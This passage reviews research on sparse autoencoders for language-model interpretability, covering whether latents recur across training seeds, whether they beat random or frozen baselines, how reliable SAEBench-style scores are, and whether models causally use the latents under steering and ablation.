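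The stricter rule has a point, because two latents can add the same direction on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, shows how much this can matter. Li copied autoencoders trained on image models and shuffled the encoders among the latents. Every decoder direction still had a perfect match, but ablating a latent and ablating its match never changed the model's output in nearly the same way. Li also gives a formula for how much the contributions of two latents differ, relative to the size of the first:

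$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how closely the two latents' activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with perfectly matched activations and the best possible $r$, the formula gives $1 - c^2$. At the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$, this is 0.51, so two latents can count as the same even though about half of what one adds is missing from the other.

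The two studies also differ in model, dictionary size, training length and the part of the network they examine. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes, since dictionary size doesn't have a consistent effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model than either, the unstable share never exceeded 5%. So the decline in shared features that Paulo and Belrose found in larger dictionaries doesn't always occur.

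Song and colleagues report a third figure, 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, but it is an average cosine rather than a share of latents. An average of 0.5, for example, could mean that half the latents recur exactly and half are perpendicular to everything, or that all of them are off by 60 degrees, as in the rotated triangle. Song and colleagues also report that about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and that the average was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

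### ReLU against TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. This helps to explain why the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared had close matches for 94% of their latents, as those used ReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern and measured what it costs:

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
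|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |

The triangle suggests a reason. TopK treats all descriptions with the same number of active latents as equally good, and a larger $k$ allows more of them. The L1 penalty still favors descriptions with a smaller total activation strength.

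Song and colleagues instead found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven designs in tests on Pythia-160M. They had tuned each design for consistency, and their standard ReLU autoencoder had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average consistency. The advantage of ReLU may also not extend to other kinds of model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 across seeds for ReLU autoencoders on the image model CLIP.

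### Attempts to make runs agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If latents change from run to run, researchers have to redo every label and circuit built on them, and nobody can replicate the findings. Song and colleagues also reply to those who say that a useful decomposition is enough, arguing that a decomposition is more useful when its latents stay the same across runs.

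Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to make features more consistent across runs by restricting the dictionary. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of actual activations, with positive weights that add up to 1, which keeps it out of regions with no data. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. On image models, ordinary TopK autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 across seeds, and the archetypal ones scored much higher with similar reconstruction error. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this stability to how the runs were initialised and how stability was measured. In practice the dictionary is usually built from a fixed set of cluster centres, so two runs that share those centres are more likely to agree for that reason alone. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text and couldn't get competitive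 reconstruction.

Their own solution is to pool latents across runs. They merged near-duplicates from several dictionaries, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents and reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one. During this training, however, some of the chosen latents drifted towards directions that rarely recur, so those directions must be of some use for reconstruction.

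Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the autoencoder's weights. In Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, and steering succeeded about twice as often. The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 live in one case. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary one of that size to check.

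Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to suit the theory. They also checked whether the same latents were active on the same tokens, since similar dictionaries don't guarantee this. On Pythia-160M, two ordinary TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both. Each run had 40 active latents per token, so about 23 were shared. Allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 63%.

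A more powerful encoder made the runs almost identical on artificial data with known, randomly oriented features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999. On Pythia, it reconstructed activations better than any other version, but its runs agreed slightly less than those of ordinary TopK autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of training. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, have no single sparse description.

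### More training data

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more text, the share of unstable features fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but the latents needed much more data, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has settled. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed the strict rule was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU, it rose from 28% to 47%.

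These figures may make the method look better than it is. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose noticed a similar problem in earlier work that matched latents between layers of Gemma 2, where all the autoencoders shared one seed.

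Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes two runs converge on the same dictionary only if training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique. If many dictionaries are equally good, two runs can still learn different ones, however much text they train on.

### Does a real feature have to recur?

A feature can be real even if retraining doesn't find it again. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, all twenty features in the shared plane were real because the researchers had put them there, but the autoencoders failed to find them. A separate procedure recovered some of them from what the autoencoder left unexplained on examples where a single unstable latent was active. This procedure requires the number of features as an input, so it isn't a practical method, but it shows that the information was present.

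Autoencoders with more latents than they need can also recover the true features and still differ between runs. Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 latents to recover 80 known features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between runs was only 0.77 because each run used its surplus latents differently.

A latent's failure to reappear after retraining is weak evidence about that latent and stronger evidence about the dictionary. If two runs produce different lists of latents, at most one can be the complete and unique list that Leask and colleagues' definition of canonical units requires. Nelson and colleagues therefore call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for anyone looking for a model's true mechanism.

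Recurrence across training runs doesn't make a latent real, since a compound like "blue square" could also recur in every run. PCA has no random seed and returns the same directions every time, but that doesn't make principal components the model's units. A method can also produce more consistent results by restricting what it can find, and ReLU autoencoders are highly stable but explain less of the activations.

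Even latents that match well across seeds may affect a model's output differently. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings on image models, then compared the effects of ablating a latent and ablating its match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting, and none did when Li shuffled the matches.

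Latents that recur across autoencoder training runs on GPT-2 are still the better candidates for units of the model, because they are easier to label and carry most of the information that the model's predictions depend on. For the rest, a realist could say that the real unit is the subspace a group of latents spans, and that only the axes differ between runs. A label on one of those latents would then describe an axis from one particular run, and researchers would have to study the group together.

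## Whether trained features can be told from random ones

A latent can recur in every training run and still reflect only a pattern in the text, as in the software licence example. Researchers check for this with a null test, in which they repeat a measurement in a setting where there was nothing meaningful to learn. If the score is just as high there, the original score isn't evidence of meaningful features.

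What a comparison with a random baseline shows depends on whether the transformer or the autoencoder is random. If the transformer is random, readable latents must come from the text, the architecture or the fitting method. If the transformer is trained but part of the autoencoder is random, the transformer may still have all its features, and the comparison tests how much of the score depends on the autoencoder having found them.

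### A transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues randomised their one-layer transformer by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. Latents from the shuffled model had a higher median activity score than those from the trained model.

The shuffled model's latents fall into two groups. Many respond to a single token, such as "file", "nature" or the full stop, even when they are only weakly active. Claude could easily label these and predict their activity. The rest respond to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. The researchers could not make sense of these latents, which had automated scores about as low as neurons' scores. The trained model had fewer single-token latents, but its other latents scored higher than the shuffled model's, a difference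 that the median score does not show.

Scoring by hand favoured the trained model, partly because the scorer also gave points for a sensible effect on the output. These effects separated the two models most clearly. Claude predicted them from the labels with 74% accuracy for the trained model but only 50% for the random one, which is no better than guessing.

### Random transformers with billions of parameters

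Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of the trained models and of three random versions:

- one in which every weight is random noise, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaces
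- one that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input tokens) and randomises everything else
- Pythia as it was before any training

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector every time it appeared.

A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage activated the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Reconstruction was broadly similar for trained and random versions.

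Heap and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The output is also a sparse sum, with the same strengths $z$ but new directions. If a word or topic had its own direction in the input, it still has one after a random layer, and an autoencoder can find it.

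Real layers are also nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network. The output was almost as easy to describe sparsely when the input was unstructured noise as when it had known sparse features. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparse structure as well as preserve structure already in the text. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

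Another measure did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its activity that falls on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and then the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent's entropy is 0 if it responds to only one token, and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The control had high entropy in every layer and its labels were useless, so high entropy alone doesn't identify a trained model. Only the trained models had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had labels that worked.

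Heap and colleagues write that automated scores effectively distinguished random from trained models in the earlier one-layer study. That is true of the predictions about output, but the automated activity scores were higher for the shuffled model. The two studies therefore agree more than Heap and colleagues suggest. In both, random transformers score well largely because single-token latents are easy to label, and the trained models also have more complex latents. The studies differ on small models, where Heap and colleagues found that the trained version scored higher. It is hard to say why, because they used a different scoring method and studied the residual stream instead of an MLP.

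A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the labelling procedure partly explained it. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scores and don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from a trained transformer than from a random one.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

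A null test can show that a score is too easy to achieve, but not which features an autoencoder has missed. To find that out, researchers need data with known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated such data by placing 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and building each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

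Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features are present at once. The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the settings matched the data exactly. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation allows fewer alternative solutions.

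In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

A short calculation shows how an autoencoder can explain so much variance with the wrong directions. Given 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any particular vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Using that direction explains $0.35^2$, or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. If we then pick the direction closest to what remains, and so on, the share left after 20 picks is about

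$$(1 - 0.12)^{20} \approx 0.08$$

A random dictionary could therefore explain about 92% of the variance with 20 active latents. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once and would do worse than this step-by-step search, but explaining 71% of the variance doesn't require correct directions.

The few features that the autoencoders recovered in the realistic version were almost all among the most common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that misses most features may therefore still describe much of a typical activation correctly. It would still miss the rare features, though, and differences in frequency can't explain the failures when all features were equally common.

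### A more realistic test

The features in that experiment occur independently, whereas features in text tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* adds this kind of dependence to a set of 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a narrow feature can be present only if its broader parent is. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

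The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and gives it an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most occurrences of the feature and on little else. The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the information needed to detect the features was present in linear form.

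Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so the shortfall has to come from the autoencoders, including their limited size. This supports the realist's reply that poor latents may come from the training method rather than the model. But it also means an autoencoder can fail to list a model's features correctly even if the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is true.

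The benchmark also supports the calculation about random directions. Matching pursuit autoencoders select latents much like the search described above. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the variance explained by these autoencoders rose, even though their latents matched the true features less well, while the variance explained by the other designs fell.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, the true features' average similarity to their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka had scored highest in the benchmark's own tests, which didn't include TopK. The two teams measured recovery differently and probably used different training settings. The very low recovery in the experiment with 3,200 features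 may therefore depend partly on how the team trained its autoencoders.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

For real models, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what the autoencoder can learn. In the frozen-decoder baseline, every latent keeps a random decoder direction, and training changes only the encoder and the biases. In the frozen-encoder baseline, random encoder weights determine what each latent responds to, and training changes only its threshold and decoder direction. In the soft-frozen baseline, training can change the decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

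They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, and compared them on four measures. Three of the measures are reconstruction, interpretability and probing. Reconstruction is the explained variance. Interpretability is how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicts from a latent's label whether the latent is active. Probing tests how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text.

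The fourth measure, causal editing, copies selected latent values from one word to another. For example, copying selected values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the other facts unchanged.

The study's headline figures compare an ordinary autoencoder with the best baseline on each measure. The baselines score 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieves all four scores, however. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma, with 160 latents active per token:

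| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen baseline does well on reconstruction and editing, but the frozen decoder is better at probing. The baselines with a completely frozen encoder or decoder explain far less variance than the trained autoencoder. The frozen encoder also does much worse on interpretability: only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5). So the claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders is mainly true of the soft-frozen one.

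With three training runs in each setting, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. With so few runs, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

Causal editing scores are not very informative at the other two layers the researchers tested, because a baseline can come close to the trained autoencoder's score without doing any useful editing. An edit that changes nothing fails the first part of the test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, but it still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained autoencoder.

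### What a frozen autoencoder can still learn

The frozen-decoder baseline still has a fully trained encoder, so it isn't a null test for every measure. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can learn to respond to French text even if the latent's decoder direction is random. A good score therefore shows that these two measures don't test decoder directions, but the latent's activity may still be meaningful.

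A large dictionary also helps raise probing scores. The Gemma autoencoders have 73,728 latents, and the test uses the one that best fits the concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many candidates, some will fit by chance.

Random directions can also account for much of the reconstruction. By the same calculation as before, picking 160 of 73,728 random directions one at a time could explain about 73% of a vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The frozen decoder reached 57% with random directions drawn to follow the spread of real activations, but only 43% with directions spread evenly over the space.

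The soft-frozen baseline is the hardest to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues describe its changes as "vanishingly small adjustments", and calculate that the chance of any latent being able to line up exactly with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a latent to turn by 37 degrees. If it starts in a random direction $r$, at right angles to a feature $f$, it can reach

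$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. If five such latents are active at equal strength, their random parts largely cancel, and their sum has a similarity of about 0.86 with the feature.

The researchers also tested tighter limits on how far the directions could turn. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the baseline explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. A frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions explained 43% and scored 0.56. Single-latent probing scored 0.64 with the tight limit and 0.67 with the frozen decoder. Learning the directions therefore seems to matter for reconstruction and editing but hardly affects the probing score.

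Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary autoencoders also seemed to stay near their starting points. After a tenth of its training, a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its decoder directions at that point still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. The researchers suspect that autoencoders get most of their performance from small changes to random directions, which is called lazy training.

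Lazy training can't explain the stable GPT-2 latents from the previous section, which reappeared in nearly every run with a similarity of at least 0.7. If every direction had stayed within the soft-frozen limit, even the best-placed latents from two runs, turned as far as possible towards the same feature, would have a similarity of only about 0.5, because each would keep a large part of its own random start. The stable latents must have moved further than that. A soft-frozen autoencoder should therefore fail a test of agreement between runs, although an ordinary one passes it for only some of its latents.

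The study presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of the method itself. It recommends training all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as any new design, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

### How reliable the scores are

Small gaps between a trained autoencoder and a baseline mean little if the scores are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six measures from *SAEBench*, the standard collection of tests. He scored the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of them with the ground truth on artificial data.

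The repeated scoring used an existing autoencoder for the same Gemma layer as the table above. When probing with a single latent, two scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.03 between the trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen decoder is below that threshold, although each score is averaged over three training runs. With the best five latents, the threshold falls to 0.012 and the gap grows to 0.05. Probing may therefore separate trained autoencoders from those with frozen decoders better than the single-latent scores suggest.

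Two of the measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and tests whether ablating the latents for the unwanted concept removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and tests whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories. When Chanin ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one.

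Tests on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* confirmed the problem. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and gave it an encoder that was always right. With the usual setting of 10 ablated latents, spurious correlation removal ranked this dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. At the same setting, targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how well the decoder directions matched the true ones. He recommends that researchers stop using either measure.

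Probing did much better. For features that the dictionary could be expected to cover, probing scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the match between learned and true directions, depending on the task and the number of latents used. But the easiest version of the test, detecting single features with 16 latents, barely distinguished between autoencoders. Almost all of them were over 99% accurate, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable measure overall was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

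None of the measures helps much in choosing between similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains each variant only once could easily mistake chance variation between seeds for a better design.

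Chanin couldn't check automated labels or causal editing against known features, because both need real language and the artificial data has none. The soft-frozen baseline came closest to a fully trained autoencoder on these same two measures.

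## Whether the model uses the features

A latent can recur in every training run and outscore a random baseline while playing no part in what the model does next. Take a latent labelled "the subject is plural". Someone who says that the model uses it could mean any of these things:

- The latent is active when the subject is plural.
- Changing the latent changes the verb.
- The model needs the latent, and tends to choose the wrong verb without it.
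- Later layers treat the latent as one unit, so splitting it or merging it with a neighbour would misdescribe the computation.

Reading the passages where a latent is active can establish that it tracks plural subjects, and steering can establish that it changes the verb. Neither can establish that the model needs it, because a strong enough push works even along a badly aligned direction. Suppose later layers read plural number by taking the activation's dot product with a direction $u$ of length 1, and that a plural subject normally contributes a strength $s$ along $u$. Steering with a latent's direction $d$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the reading by

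$$\alpha\,(d \cdot u) = \alpha c$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. At $c = 0.1$ the latent has little to do with plural number, but a push of $\alpha = 10s$ has the same effect as a plural subject. On real text, the latent might never come near that value. Later layers are also nonlinear, so a very large push may set off computations that ordinary text never does.

Nor does successful steering show that the latent is a unit, as the coloured shapes illustrated.

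An intervention can also fail even when the model uses the feature, either because the model has a backup pathway or because the test is flawed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audited autoencoders on data with known features. Its first steering code always pushed a latent in the positive direction. One latent's direction was nearly opposite to its feature, so the push went the wrong way, a ReLU clipped the result, and the code recorded an effect of exactly zero.

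### Steering at natural strengths

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined two latents that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. The latents come from Gemma 2 2B, and the tests used the chat version of that model. One latent is more active on names, such as those of films and basketball players, when the model can recall facts about them, and the other is more active when it can't.

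The published steering result held up. On 400 questions about unknown names, adding a vector to the activation along the unknown-name direction raised the share of replies that declined to answer from 33% to 79%. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation.

Che and Li then edited the latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range changed the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the value that steering reaches, which is higher than in any unedited activation, raised the share by 12 points. The rest of the original effect presumably came from also steering the later tokens of the prompt.

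The known-name latent did no better on a test with aliases. The model answers questions about "Battlefield Play4Free" more accurately than questions about "BFP4F", which is the same game. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the rare-name one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

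For a fuller comparison, Che and Li paired questions about known names ($c_0$) with similar questions about unknown ones ($c_1$). Let $Y(c, Z)$ be the average rate of declining on question $c$ when the latent has the value $Z$, and let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be its natural values on the two questions. Installing the unknown-name value in the known-name question reproduces this share of the natural difference:

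$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}$$

In removal, researchers make the opposite swap and measure how much of the difference disappears. In rescue, they disturb an earlier layer, restore the latent's normal value at a later layer, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

Che and Li applied the same tests to two other kinds of candidate. The first is the direction from the average activation on known names to the average on unknown names, which can be computed without an autoencoder. The second is a group of 147 latents in Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had linked to the choice between singular and plural verbs.

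| Candidate | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Difference of averages, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 verb-agreement latents, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

With 148 pairs of questions, none of the four figures for the single latents is clearly different from zero. The tests can detect an effect, though, because setting a separately fitted refusal direction to its natural value raised refusals by 29 points.

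In Llama, installing the averaged direction is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, as one would expect if other components carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the averaged direction has a much larger effect than installing it, which would fit a behaviour that needs several components at once. A study that ran only one of these tests could have concluded either that models use such directions or that they do not.

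The Pythia result is the strongest evidence here that a model uses what its latents represent, and it held for nouns that were not used to choose the latents. But the experiment changed all 147 latents together. A dictionary that split the same part of the activation into different latents would have produced the same edit. The result is therefore evidence that the model uses what the latents represent as a group, but it leaves open whether each latent is a separate unit in the model.

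The results also depended on how the latent values were set. Adding the requested change along the decoder directions gave the figures above. When Che and Li instead adjusted the activation until the encoder's output almost exactly matched the requested values, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the activation as input, not the encoder's output, so matching the requested values more closely can make the edit a worse imitation of what the model does.

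### Latents for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents tied to one word and its variants, the simplest they could find. They ablated such latents in every layer of five models, including two with two sets of autoencoders each, for a total of 208 layers. After each ablation, they measured the drop in the model's score for that word as the next token and compared it with the drop from ablating other latents of similar strength. Ablating the single-word latents caused a significantly larger drop in 178 of the 208 layers.

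The researchers picked latents whose decoder directions resemble a word's embedding, so removing one might lower the word's score largely because of that resemblance. To check, they compared these latents with others that were similarly aligned, and the difference remained in eight of nine cases.

Still, the experiment shows a consistent influence more than it shows that the latents are "necessary". More than half of the latents respond to ordinary nouns, and ablating one of those lowered the word's score by 0.063 on average. If no other score changed, this would cut the odds of the word by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.52, which would cut the odds by about 40%. The score is also for the same word coming next wherever the latent is active, and that word often wouldn't fit there.

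In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a feature lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times more in the last quarter of the layers than in the first quarter. Ablations in early layers instead disrupted the layers after them.

The results also differed between sets of autoencoders. With Llama Scope, a public set for Llama, the word's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of latents, which suggests that other active latents carried much the same information. With Gemma Scope, Google's public set, this was true of 62% to 71% of latents on Gemma 2. Because Llama and Gemma are different models, the comparison is weak evidence of what the autoencoders alone contribute.

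Comparisons within one model are more informative. On Gemma 3 1B, ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK autoencoders. When Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of latents for the same word, ablating the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers more than ablating its Gemma Scope match. The activation function doesn't seem to be the reason, because changing only that function on one layer produced a difference in the opposite direction.

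The effect of ablating the latent for a word depends on which autoencoder found it. If the latent were a unit the model itself uses, the effect should be much the same for each autoencoder. Differences in splitting and absorption between the dictionaries could explain the variation.

### Latents that direct attention

A latent may also have a function that no description of the text it activates on would reveal, like the loop counter in Lewis Smith's essay. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for such functions by multiplying latents' directions by the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without running any text through the models.

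Liu and Deng first multiplied each latent's encoder direction by the model's input embeddings to see which tokens tend to activate it, and its decoder direction by the output weights to see which next tokens it makes more likely. They called a latent semantic if its top tokens were close variants of one another and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma passed the output test, with more at the two ends of the network than in the middle. That share depends on the thresholds they chose, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they varied them.

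In Llama, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last, while latents that respond to particular input tokens were common early and almost absent after the first third of the layers. The two roles are separated this clearly only in Llama, probably because it uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to predict them, while Gemma uses one matrix for both.

Other latents affect attention. In an attention layer, each token has a query and a key, and it attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. Liu and Deng found latents whose directions should make a token attend to only a few others, and latents that should make a token's key match many queries.

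Ablations supported both kinds of prediction. On the text that most activated a semantic latent, removing it changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a matched latent that had failed the test. In the typical pair, removing a query latent changed attention in the predicted place at least 43 times as much as removing its match. For key latents, the ratio was 9 to 37. The tests used natural activations, so the worry about oversized steering doesn't apply, but they used only each latent's strongest activations. The attention tests also went no further than the next layer, so they don't show that the model's answer would change.

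The number of attention specialists in Gemma 2 rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to all of them. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, doesn't show the pattern. Liu and Deng take this as a sign that latents reflect the model's architecture. But their calculation includes the attention weights, so almost any set of directions might produce the same pattern.

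### Latents against simpler methods

Several groups asked in 2025 whether latents can do anything useful that a simpler method can't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 500 concepts for each layer studied, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote passages with and without each concept.

For detection, the score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent its English was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

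| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Much of the latents' deficit in detection comes from their labels. Wu and colleagues partly blame automated labels, which tend to describe tokens and miss abstract concepts. When they ignored the labels and used the training examples to pick the latent that best separated the passages, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was worse than the latents at steering. So a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it, whether or not the direction comes from an autoencoder.

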